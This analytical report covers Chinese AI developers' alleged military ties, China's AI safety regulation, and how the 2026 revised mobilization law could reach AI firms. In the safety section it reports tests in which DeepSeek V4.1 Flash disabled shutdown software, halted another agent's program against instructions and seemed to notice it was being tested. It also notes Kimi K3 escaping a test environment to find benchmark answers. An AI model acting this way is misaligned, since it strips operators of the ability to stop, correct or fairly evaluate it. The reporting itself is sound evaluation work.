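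Reuters could not independently verify the procurement figures, and DeepSeek did not respond to its questions. The official's count is much larger than the dozen tenders Reuters later described, but it covered a wider group of organizations, so the two figures do not necessarily conflict. Neither figure separates records that named DeepSeek as a supplier from those that only asked for a system using its model. The allegation of direct services is the most important, but no public documents accompany it.

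The US House of Representatives' committee on China published a report on DeepSeek in April 2025. It alleged that the company sent American users' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state telecoms company that the US government considers linked to China's military. It also accused DeepSeek of censoring answers, copying American models and using restricted chips. The evidence on data concerned the route the records could take and did not include a specific request from a Chinese agency that DeepSeek had fulfilled.

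China's Foreign Ministry had already rejected the general accusation in February 2025, when several governments restricted DeepSeek's app. A spokesperson said that China had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally, and never would. Like Huawei's assurances about backdoors, this statement does not cover data that a company collects legally.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba provided technical support for Chinese military operations against American targets and gave the Chinese authorities access to customer data. The newspaper could not verify the allegations, and Alibaba called them false. Both the memo and the denial are weak evidence, because the memo is unpublished and comes from a rival government, and Alibaba has secrecy duties.

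On 8 September 2026, US law enforcement and intelligence agencies widened the accusations, saying that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, had used the outputs of American models on a large scale to speed up the training of their own. According to Sputnik's summary, the agencies added that the Chinese government might know about the practice and that the practice could strengthen China's military and its capacity for cyberattacks. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied the next day that China's AI progress came from its own efforts and open cooperation, and asked Washington not to make false accusations.

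Even if the agencies are right, copying an American model to build a better commercial product is not the same as working for the army. A contract naming a developer as the supplier, or a detailed account from the engineers involved, would be much better evidence of military work than another tender that mentions DeepSeek.

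## Safety practices of Chinese AI developers, 2023 to 2026

An army or intelligence service can override only the safety practices that a developer already has. By late 2026, Chinese developers had to check in detail what their public chatbots say, above all for political content. Checks for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or helping with biological weapons, were mostly voluntary. Companies published very little about loss of control, in which a model acts in ways its operators cannot correct or stop.

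The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A "safety assessment" in a Chinese rule can therefore be a check for banned speech, a search for software flaws, or a test of whether a model helps people build weapons.

### Mandatory checks on public services

The main binding rules are the interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. The internet regulator's April draft would have required developers to guarantee that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which no developer could do. Chinese scholars objected publicly and companies such as Baidu lobbied privately, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and the July version reflected many of the scholars' suggestions. Regulators relaxed the rule within three months, in peacetime and while China's leaders feared falling behind the United States.

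Article 4 of the measures requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or harms national unity. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could sway public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice covers nearly every public chatbot. Before launch, a developer typically goes through these steps:

1. It tests its training data and the model's answers against a technical standard.
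2. It sends the results and documents about the model to the provincial office of the internet regulator.
3. Provincial and national officials review the file and put their own questions to the model.
4. The regulator adds the service to a public list, and the developer can open it to the public.

TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee associated with the internet regulator, published the standard in February 2024, and a national version took effect in November 2025. The national version is formally a recommendation, but a developer that ignores it will struggle to complete the filing.

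The 2024 text lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates core socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions sampled from a second bank, which contains questions it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of the questions in a third bank, which it should answer, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse everything.

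The 31 risks do not include loss of control. Under the 2024 text, developers should pay attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to the use of AI for malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it contains no test for any of these.

Tests of Moonshot's models suggest that developers concentrate their effort on what the regulator checks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested a newer model, Kimi K3, on cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting them. The comparison is only suggestive because the models and the kinds of test were different.

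Since September 2025, China has required services to put visible labels on AI-generated content that might mislead people and to embed hidden markers in the files. The labels help people recognize fakes but do not affect what a model can do. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, has experts grade AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2025). The index noted that binding rules on labeling and incident reporting gave Chinese firms a stronger baseline on some measures.

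Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law is the only provision on AI safety in a statute of this rank, and it does not require companies to do any testing.

### Voluntary commitments and frameworks

In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed safety commitments organized by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models to find weaknesses, and be open about what the models can do, but they face no penalty for breaking these promises.

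Zhipu (now Z.ai) had already made a more specific promise in May 2024, when it signed international commitments at a summit in Seoul. Signatories agreed to publish a framework for severe risks by February 2025, stating which capabilities would be too dangerous and what the company would do if it found them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Z.ai had still not published a framework, and neither had Alibaba or DeepSeek.

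The most detailed Chinese AI safety framework comes from outside the big commercial developers. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published it in July 2025. It covers misuse, accidents and loss of control, and sets "yellow lines", which call for stronger safeguards, and "red lines", which no model should cross. The laboratory then tested about 20 Chinese and Western models. *LLM bias; China cares about the same safety risks as us*, an issue of the Import AI newsletter, described the results as similar to those of Western labs. Chinese researchers know how to run these tests, but no company has to use the framework.

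Official thinking has moved in the same direction. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that Chinese discussion of catastrophic risks had become more concrete and that China had launched a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes in February 2025. In September 2025, TC260 and other bodies issued version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of control over AI and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance, but regulators often turn guidance into standards later.

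State-affiliated testers have also examined some of these risks, but outsiders learn little from their work. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, started a safety benchmark in April 2024 with topics such as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". Later rounds were narrower and did not attribute scores to companies, according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?* (2025).

CAICT published ratings of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reported that CAICT rated the risk of one model as "controllable", three as low and nine as medium. The other two were presumably rated higher. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the authorities had begun building another benchmark that year for problems such as data leaks and false answers.

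| Instrument | Legal force | Banned content | Dangerous capabilities | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures, 2023 | Binding | Main concern | No specific test | No |
| TC260 standard, 2024 and 2025 | Recommended, but used for filing | Detailed tests | Mentioned in 2024, no test | Mentioned in 2024, no test |
| Labeling rules, 2025 | Binding | Labels only | No | No |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Statute, but no duty on companies | Not specific | General risk monitoring | Not specific |
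| Industry commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | Not specific | General promise to test | Not specific |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework, 2025 | Voluntary | Not the focus | Yes | Yes |
| Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | Guidance | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What developers disclose and how they score

Chinese developers publish very few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 and found published safety results for 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results available by launch. The companies may have run private tests, and the filing process requires some testing, so the count measures openness better than safety. It also gives equal weight to minor variants that few developers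 anywhere would document separately.

For the 2026 AI Safety Index, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence available up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, the American company with the highest score, is included here for comparison.

| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (score out of 4.3) | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
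| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |

Z.ai and Alibaba did best on current harms, which include privacy, watermarking and scores on standard safety tests. This area is also the closest to what Chinese regulators check. All three Chinese companies failed on existential safety, which covers plans and research for keeping very capable AI under control. Companies outside China also received low grades. Meta failed on existential safety, and the American company xAI and the French company Mistral failed overall.

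The grades depend heavily on public evidence, which puts secretive companies at a disadvantage. Z.ai was the only one of the three Chinese companies to answer the institute's survey. The reviewers found Alibaba more open than its peers about its models' tendency toward misaligned behavior, and credited Z.ai with some protections against the risks of using its models internally.

The reviewers mainly criticized the three companies for leaving safety to the government. The Future of Life Institute attributed their ratings largely to Chinese regulation and described full reliance on official guidance as "complete passivity" toward the risks of highly advanced AI. If regulators stopped asking for tests, a company that tests mainly at their request would have few safety practices of its own.

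Independent Chinese testing of named models is rarer still. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that the model was safer than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including one on blackmail. But when warned of an imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

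In another test, the model stopped a different AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions to leave that program alone. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use. The group used DeepSeek's public service and took no money from the company. No Chinese rule required DeepSeek to look for the gap between 39% and 2%, which matters to anyone who deploys the model because it means that a line of instructions can determine whether the model resists shutdown.

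### Moonshot and the hacking data

Moonshot has done more than most Chinese developers to limit a dangerous capability and publish the effect. Its Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, had modest hacking ability compared with the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested whether it could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which was the most serious outcome. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. In August, K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment and finding a benchmark's answers online.

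Moonshot then trained a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and found that its hacking skill rose steadily with further training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, described how the company traced the rise to two sources:

- security material in the general data used partway through training;
- security tasks in the reinforcement learning, the stage where a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever works.

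Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the hacking tasks, while a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. K3, which Moonshot had offered in July, solved 33.3%, and a rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7%. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, so the released model was still far better at hacking than K3.

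This fits Moonshot's stated aim "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Under that principle, Moonshot could release a dangerous model as long as more dangerous ones were already public. The company said that K3.1 Pro still trailed closed models that had been available for at least three months, and that open models help defenders check old software. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because developers run closed models on their own servers and can block users. Moonshot planned to publish K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November, and it could not withdraw them once other people had downloaded them.

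No Chinese safety rule required the cuts. About a week before the announcement, however, the government had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws. Moonshot may have made the cuts to avoid the proposed controls, although it did not give them as a reason. Because the draft applies to exports, it would not stop a Chinese agency from using such tools.

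The training run also produced the version that scored 90.5%, and Moonshot presumably still has it. That version would be more useful than the public one to an agency that wanted a hacking model. Removing training data makes a skill harder to restore than training the model to refuse does, because someone has to supply the missing material. But Moonshot has the data, chips and engineers to do so. Its restraint therefore protects against strangers who download the model much more than against an authority that can direct the company.

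### Research, internal use and the army

Under Article 2 of the 2023 measures, the filing system covers only generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. The article exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there.

The measures therefore don't require a security assessment when a developer trains a model, uses it to write the company's own code or lets it run experiments. Those uses matter for misalignment because a model working inside a developer may have access to training systems and unreleased weights. A private version for a single ministry or contractor would probably also be exempt, though lawyers could argue over whether a service sold to many businesses is. Other laws still apply to these companies, and the new police inspection measures allow officers to examine their algorithm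 controls.

A general AI law drafted by Chinese legal scholars would have closed part of this gap. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) would place extra duties on developers of "critical AI", which includes foundation models above a certain size. They would have to assess its security at least once a year and report to the regulator. Article 77 would require developers of general-purpose AI to use "value alignment and other technical means" to make it safe, and to report the results of regular assessments. The article could cover today's large chatbots, because the draft defines general-purpose AI as AI with broad cognitive abilities that can be applied in multiple fields.

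Article 95 of the draft exempts scientific research and free, open-source AI, which might put the published weights of DeepSeek and Moonshot outside its scope. It also leaves the military development and use of AI to separate rules from the Central Military Commission. Civilian agencies would get no such exemption, because Article 84 applies the draft to state organs, a term that would ordinarily include the police and the Ministry of State Security. The government has not adopted the draft, and it put off a comprehensive AI law in favor of smaller changes to existing rules.

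Statutes already in force treat the military in the same way. Article 54 of the Data Security Law leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission, and the Cybersecurity Law does the same for military networks. The 2023 measures contain no military exemption, but they apply only to services offered to the public, so they would not cover a model on a closed army network. Even without a mobilization or an emergency, the civilian filing system would not require anyone to test a commercial model that the army had adapted.

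The army may test its models anyway. Commanders have good reason to want systems that work and obey orders, and military rules could be stricter than civilian ones. But the commission publishes few of its technical rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether they require tests for deception or resistance to shutdown. The clearest public commitment is a narrow agreement between Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

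It is also hard to tell which developers this affects. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attached an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force to a November report on Chinese models. The Future of Life Institute reports that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have denied American allegations of military ties. The public filing list cannot settle the dispute, because a model built only for the army would not need to be listed.

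## The mobilization law as revised in August 2026

The revised mobilization law does not mention artificial intelligence and contains no provision on AI safety. It covers AI developers through general terms such as "data", "software" and "emerging fields". Legislators added some of the most important wording only at the second and last reading.

### Two readings in four months

The economic planning commission and the Central Military Commission's mobilization department wrote the first version, according to the official explanation of the draft. The Ministry of Justice then revised it with those two bodies and the military's legal bureau, after consulting central agencies, local governments and the armed forces. The explanation does not list the internet regulator, which leads on China's AI rules, among the drafters, though it may have commented as one of the central agencies consulted.

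The draft went to the NPC Standing Committee for its first reading on 27 April 2026, as Xinhua reported. It had 80 articles. It already included "development interests" in the trigger and added data and software to the supplies that military contractors must hold. The second draft followed on 25 August. Xinhua's report on the August session lists its main additions:

- a definition of mobilization;
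- fuller rules on collecting, using and protecting data;
- a commitment to apply advanced technology and develop mobilization forces in emerging fields;
- a ban on inventing or spreading false information about mobilization.

The Standing Committee passed the law three days later, and Xi Jinping signed the order publishing it the same day. The law took effect on 1 October and has 14 chapters and 82 articles, according to Xinhua. The bill had two readings instead of the usual three, which the Legislation Law allows when there is broad agreement on a bill. Legislators therefore had only one four-day session to consider the clause on emerging fields, which has since attracted much of the foreign attention.

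The two extra articles are Article 8, on emerging fields, and Article 38, on deferring call-ups. The numbers of later articles appear to have increased by two. For example, Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), a brief from a company that sells research on Chinese firms, cites the draft's Article 58 as Article 60 of the final law. The April draft is a detailed but imperfect guide to the law's chapters on defense service, requisition, special measures and penalties. Legislators changed some of their content before the vote, most visibly by adding expropriation.

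### What can trigger mobilization

Article 2 defines mobilization as the state's response to a threat to sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or development interests. The state converts economic and social strength into defense strength and switches rapidly from peace to war. Under Article 13, the Standing Committee can order general or partial mobilization when any of these five interests is threatened.

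Of the grounds for mobilization in the revised law, only "development interests" is new. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing Is Preparing a Legal Framework for Mobilizing Resources* (2026) describes the wider grounds as the key change but lists unity and security among the additions. JETRO's Japanese translation of the 2010 law shows that both were already in Article 1. The National Defense Law had allowed mobilization over development interests since 2021, so the revision made the two laws consistent on this point.

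The law does not define the term. 愛傳媒's *大陸國防動員法16年來首次大修 增加以黨領軍、習近平強軍思想、平戰轉換條文* (2026), a Taiwanese news comparison of the old and new texts, interprets it as covering overseas interests, economic development and the security of technology supply chains. Under that interpretation, a foreign ban on selling chips to China could be grounds for mobilization. The leadership would decide whether a ban was serious enough. Mobilizing over trade alone would cost the economy a great deal.

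The revised law allows mobilization short of war, as the Institute for the Study of War says, but so did the 2010 law. The Library of Congress (2010) summarized the earlier law's trigger as a threat to sovereignty and security. The institute's briefing, quoted in Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*, ties use of the revised law to a "direct threat". That is the condition for the emergency clause in Article 14, but Article 13 requires only a threat, so the ordinary threshold is lower than the briefing suggests.

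Article 14 lets the State Council and the Central Military Commission respond to a direct threat and report at the same time, but they may take only necessary measures that the law itself provides. Which measures those are is less clear. Most of the law's heavier powers, including the priority given to military supplies, begin "after the state decides to implement national defense mobilization". The more convincing reading is that a decision under Article 14 is enough, so officials could start requisitioning equipment before the legislature's Standing Committee has voted. The phrase refers to "the state" without naming the Standing Committee, and Article 14 would allow very little if only the Standing Committee could make the decision. A company could still argue for the narrower reading, because Article 13 assigns that power to the Standing Committee.

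Article 19 requires the authorities to lift mobilization measures once the threat has passed, through the same channels that approved them. It sets no maximum period, so measures could last for years if, for example, sanctions continued to threaten "development interests."

### Plans and surveys in peacetime

Just before the revision was adopted, the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao said it would write into law a system for tracking resources in peacetime and converting them quickly in war. The system extends from the army and local governments to companies and research institutes. Much of the new text concerns tracking resources in peacetime.

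Under Articles 21 to 25, the national mobilization commission organizes a national development plan for mobilization and a general plan for carrying it out. Its member agencies write plans for their own industries, and the provinces write plans for their territory. The military supplies the requirements these plans depend on. Governments at the county level and above must include mobilization preparations in their economic plans, and the military must include the implementation plans in its own preparations for war.

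The revised law also puts more pressure on officials to take mobilization work seriously. Article 5 makes agencies and local governments responsible for meeting mobilization targets, and Article 6 sets up tests of mobilization capability. In Tong's interview, Li Weihai described both as hard constraints for checking whether preparations have worked. The two articles address the old complaint that local officials gained nothing from mobilization work, although neither links the targets to promotion.

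The mobilization potential survey is the peacetime duty most likely to reach an AI developer with no military business. Under Article 26 it works as follows:

1. The state decides what the survey covers and makes it part of the government's regular statistical system.
2. Companies and other respondents provide truthful, accurate, complete and timely information.
3. Statistics offices and other agencies pass the results to the mobilization office at their level of government, which keeps them up to date.
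4. After a mobilization decision, that office may collect information directly if the usual channels cannot easily obtain it. The mobilization commission at the same level must approve.

Xu Kui said that respondents' duty to provide information was new. The April draft penalized people and companies that withheld information but did not clearly state that they had to provide it. The final law closed this gap, which a company could have exploited.

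China's drone industry shows why the survey matters. Domino Theory cites an estimate by researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology that the industry, which has roughly 70% of world production capacity, could meet only 60% of the country's wartime needs. A Beijing defense think tank attributed much of the gap to the difficulty of mobilizing civilian companies. It argued that resources are of little use in a war unless officials can identify, organize and legally allocate them. The same would apply to a data center if mobilization officials didn't know its owner and capacity.

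Article 41 of the law also encourages companies to hold more goods, technology and spare production capacity than they need for their own business. It does not list which goods, and for most companies holding these reserves is voluntary and comes with policy support. A government worried about chip supplies could use the article to encourage cloud companies to keep reserves.

### The new articles on data and technology

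Article 7 commits the state to building a data service system for mobilization. The final version adds a commitment, absent from the April version, that the state will lawfully collect and use data "closely related" to mobilization and keep it secure.

The article does not specify which agency will collect the data, which companies must provide it or what procedure applies. The survey is the clearest channel for collection so far. The Jamestown Foundation's analysis of the April draft describes the purpose as real-time knowledge of available resources and supply chain bottlenecks, which suggests officials mainly want records of stocks, capacity and locations. Officials could also use the text to support a request for a developer's training data or user records, but they would have to explain why those were closely related to mobilization. They would also need another legal provision to compel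 the company to hand them over.

Under Article 8, the state promotes the use of advanced technology in mobilization and develops mobilization forces in emerging fields. The article creates no direct duty for companies. Xu described it to Tong as a general legal basis for more detailed steps to come, so the obligations that matter to AI developers may appear later in State Council or military regulations. Li said it would help turn high-tech companies and other civilian resources into mobilization capacity.

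AI could also become a tool for running the mobilization system. Article 4 calls for raising the system's level of "informatization and intelligentization", official terms for the use of digital technology and AI. Jamestown Foundation cites a 2025 article in the armed forces' newspaper that envisaged large models automatically turning mobilization potential into usable capability and sending goods straight from factories to the battlefield. A mobilization office could buy a model for this purpose in peacetime under an ordinary contract.

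Article 11 requires everyone involved in mobilization work to protect the state secrets, trade secrets and personal information they learn. It would bar a survey official from passing a developer's chip inventory to a competitor. It would also bind the developer's own staff, who might be unable to tell foreign investors or colleagues what the government had asked.

### Products built to defense requirements

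Some civilian products and construction projects must serve defense from the design stage, without any mobilization decision. Article 27 applies this rule to projects and "important products" closely related to national defense. Articles 28 and 29 set out how it works:

1. The planning commission and the relevant military departments draw up a catalog with other ministries. The State Council and the Central Military Commission approve it.
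2. The military states its requirements for the items in the catalog.
3. Civilian agencies consult the military when they review a project, or when a manufacturer designs a product and settles its final form.
4. The company follows the defense standards in design, production and maintenance. Civilian standards take priority if they are good enough, and military standards apply if they are not.

A data center is a construction project, and a chip or perhaps a large model could be an important product. The law does not put any of them in the catalog. If the authorities added large models, the military would gain a say, even in peacetime, in how developers design them. That could improve safety if the military asked for reliability tests, or reduce it if it asked for fewer refusals.

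Datenna seems to overstate the change when it says these provisions considerably expand the range of companies that owe defense obligations. The 2010 law already had a chapter on projects and products closely related to defense, with the same title in JETRO's translation. More companies would be covered only if the catalog grew longer, and the authorities can change the catalog without revising the law.

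### Data and software for military contractors

The law's most specific new language for technology companies is in its chapter on military products. Article 45 defines these products as equipment, supplies, specialized production equipment and similar items for military use. This open-ended definition might cover an AI model that the army had ordered, but it would not cover a chatbot for the general public.

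Article 47 applies to organizations that have taken on tasks in military research, production or maintenance. In peacetime they must keep the equipment, materials, parts, technology, data and software they need for those tasks. They must also build specialist teams, write plans and hold regular drills. The April draft required drills but did not require them to be regular.

After a mobilization decision, Article 49 requires contractors to deliver on time and to the required quality. It also requires companies that supply them with energy, equipment, materials, parts, technology, data or software to put military needs first. The 2010 law had a similar priority rule for physical supplies, so the main change is the longer list.

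Both articles apply only where there is a connection to military work. A developer that adapts a model for an arms maker is probably a supplier under Article 49, as is a cloud company that provides software for a military research project. A developer with only civilian customers is neither a contractor nor a supplier. If an arms maker downloads a developer's published weights without telling the developer, the developer is harder to classify. "Supplying" ordinarily implies some dealing between the two, so publishing a model should not be enough to make the developer a supplier.

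The second paragraph of Article 49 could reach further. It requires ministries to organize "relevant units" to provide contractors with technology, staff and other support, and does not restrict these units to existing suppliers. It leaves open whether a chosen company may decline, but Article 10 obliges organizations to complete the mobilization tasks set for them. A ministry would probably rely on both articles to send a developer's engineers to help an arms maker.

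Compensation under Article 49 is narrower than the duties the law imposes. The state compensates organizations that suffer direct economic losses from taking on military research, production or maintenance tasks. A software supplier that loses civilian customers because it served a contractor first might not qualify.

Article 46 adds security assessments of military supply chains and lets the authorities act on them to strengthen weak points. 愛傳媒 interprets this as protection against foreign sanctions and technology blockades. A contractor that depended on imported AI chips would be an obvious candidate for an assessment, though Article 46 does not specify what officials could then require.

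### Call-ups and national defense service

Under the law, the state can require people to serve in the armed forces or to perform national defense service as civilians.

For call-ups, the revised law replaces "reservists" with the broader category of "reserve personnel". Xu explained that a separate statute now defines reservists more narrowly, leaving out many militia members, and that the new term covers them again. Li added that the government had dropped its special reserve zones for technical personnel and would organize these workers through their industries instead. This seems to suit software engineers better, since they have less reason than dockworkers to live near a particular base.

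After a mobilization decision, people earmarked for call-up may not leave the place where they are registered without permission. Those already elsewhere must return or wait where they are. Call-up notices can now come from military units as well as county offices. Article 38 lets some people defer on grounds listed in the law on reservists.

National defense service covers far more people. The April draft kept the 2010 age limits and the exception for specialists. It exempted groups such as teachers in compulsory education, care workers, pregnant women and people too ill to serve. People assigned to service must obey orders and keep secrets, and their employers must support them. Their usual employers continue to provide their salaries and benefits, so an AI developer would keep paying engineers assigned to the war effort.

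The draft also added cybersecurity to the list of industries whose companies must perform defense service and form specialist teams in peacetime. The others include telecoms, media, energy and defense research. Datenna reports the same list in the final law. AI and cloud computing are not on it, but it ends with the open-ended phrase "and other units". A cloud company might also count as a telecoms or cybersecurity business.

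Under the draft, the military commands the people doing this work when they support combat operations, and local governments command them when they keep order or deal with war damage. An engineer who maintained a targeting system would therefore answer to the military, while one who repaired a hospital's network after an attack would answer to the local government.

### Requisition and expropriation

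The April draft largely repeated the 2010 requisition procedure and still required a mobilization decision and a shortage in the stockpiles. It still defined civilian resources as "facilities, equipment, premises and other materials", without adding data or software, although the drafters had put both into the chapter on military contractors. A company could therefore argue that the drafters deliberately left software out of the definition.

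The draft slightly improved the compensation standard, from compensation under state rules to "fair and reasonable" compensation under those rules. It gave no formula, and nobody has a settled way to price a month of lost training time, which would leave much to negotiation.

The largest change, made after April, was the addition of expropriation. The draft's tenth chapter covered requisition and compensation, while the title in 党建网's copy of the final law covers "expropriation, requisition and compensation". Expropriation lets the government keep the property after the crisis. The draft's procedure assumed that the state would return what it took, so it is a poor guide to how expropriation works.

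The Institute for the Study of War regards expropriation as a wider power of control over civilian companies and their assets, according to Domino Theory. This is plainly true for a data center, because its owner could lose it permanently. But a 2009 amendment to the National Defense Law had already allowed expropriation for mobilization. The revision adds that power to the detailed mobilization law, which probably makes it easier to use.

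### Special measures

The April draft kept the 2010 list of special measures, including its catch-all provision, and added radio to the industries that the state may control. The others include telecoms, information networks, finance, energy and commerce. The state may also restrict the movement of people and goods. A separate article requires the authorities, after a mobilization decision, to manage all kinds of communication platforms and deal with unlawful information.

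A county government can organize a requisition, but only the State Council and the Central Military Commission can decide on special measures, even for part of a province. The province and the military command at the same level then carry them out.

The draft required officials to stay within the authority, area and period set for a measure, and to end it promptly when they no longer needed it. Datenna reports that the final law also requires special measures to meet standards of "necessity, reasonableness, and timeliness". The draft has no such general test, and Xinhua's list of the August changes does not include one, so this claim relies on Datenna's summary.

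The proportionality rule in Article 66 of the National Security Law would impose a similar limit anyway. The mobilization law's own wording would be easier for a developer to cite, but it would have the same weakness if the officials who imposed a measure also judged whether it was necessary.

### Penalties and remedies

Under the April draft, a company that breaks the law still faces the 2010 sequence of an order, compulsion and a possible fine. The grounds include:

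- refusing, delaying or falsifying information for the mobilization potential survey;
- failing to keep the reserves or specialist teams that a military task requires;
- refusing or deliberately delaying military procurement, or providing goods or services below the required quality;
- refusing or delaying requisition;
- preventing employees from answering a call-up or performing defense service.

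The draft again set no amount for the fine. The power to compel matters more for a large developer, because officials who need a data center will want to use it rather than collect a fine. Officials can also order and compel individuals to comply, and serious cases can lead to police penalties or prosecution under other laws.

Officials face discipline for abusing their powers, failing to give receipts, and not returning or paying for what they took. They also face discipline for refusing mobilization orders or delaying the plans. In a war, a superior would notice a late delivery sooner than a missing receipt, so these rules probably encourage officials to take too much.

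The draft also suspends legal deadlines and proceedings if a mobilization order makes it impossible to continue lawsuits, arbitration or claims for state compensation. This protects a company from losing a claim because the courts have closed. But a developer contesting a requisition might have to wait until the crisis is over, long after the army has used the equipment.

### What changed between 2010 and the final law

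| Subject | 2010 law | April 2026 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 72 | 80 | 82 |
| Definition of mobilization | None | None | Converting economic and social strength into defense strength (Article 2) |
| Interests whose threat allows mobilization | Sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security | Adds development interests | Same as draft (Article 13) |
| Mobilization data | No separate article | State sets up a data service system | Adds collection, use and security of data (Article 7) |
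| Emerging fields | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | State develops mobilization forces in them (Article 8) |
| Survey respondents | No express duty | Penalty for refusing, but no separate statement of the duty | Express duty to answer truthfully and in full (Article 26) |
| Supplies that contractors get first | Energy, materials, equipment, parts | Adds technology, data and software | Same as draft (Article 49) |
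| Taking civilian property | Requisition | Requisition | Requisition and expropriation (Chapter 10) |
| Limits on special measures | Set authority, area and period | Same | Reportedly adds necessity, reasonableness and timeliness |

### Beijing's account and readings in Taiwan

The Chinese government presents the law as defensive. On 24 September, a reporter asked Defense Ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin about foreign claims that China was preparing for a long, large-scale war. Jiang replied that China's mobilization follows the principles of self-defense and striking only after an enemy has struck, and that there was no need to read too much into the revision, according to Beijing News.

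This is a statement of military policy, and the law does not make it a legal condition. Article 13 requires a threat, and the government could judge that one exists before anyone attacks. But many countries prepare their economies before an attack, and doing so is compatible with a defensive strategy. The text therefore does not establish what Beijing intends.

The Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, was less reassuring. Domino Theory quotes an editorial in which the newspaper accused Western critics of making a living from the "China threat" and warned supporters of Taiwan's independence about a "sword of Damocles" above their heads. That warning makes it harder to persuade readers in Taiwan that the law is purely defensive.

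Commentary in Taiwan has focused on the wider trigger for mobilization and the danger to companies. Yang Tai-yuan, who chairs the Secure Taiwan Associate Corporation, told Radio Taiwan International that the law gives Beijing "a blank check". He argued that the authorities could requisition or expropriate any company operating in China, whether state-owned, private or foreign-owned.

Yang is right about which companies the law covers. The April draft obliged "any organization or individual" to accept lawful requisition, with no exception for foreign investors, so a Taiwanese company's data center in Shanghai would have no special protection. Requisition needs a mobilization decision and a shortage in the stockpiles, and the owner is entitled to compensation, so "blank check" overstates what the text allows. The phrase is more accurate about enforcement, because a company would struggle to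 make anyone apply those limits during a war.

### Are AI models "mobilizable assets"?

Outside the Chinese military, 愛傳媒 also counts AI among the emerging fields in Article 8, along with the "low-altitude economy" of drones and small aircraft. Its list differs from Xu's in most other respects, which shows how open to interpretation the term is. Datenna says the article brings AI "explicitly" into the law. The text does not name AI, though Datenna is probably right that the policy covers it.

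Li's statement that mobilization now extends to scheduling compute is also an interpretation. The law does not use the term "computing power". Li's conclusion is reasonable, because officials could requisition servers as equipment or direct a cloud company through special measures, but Li does not identify a new power to schedule other companies' computing.

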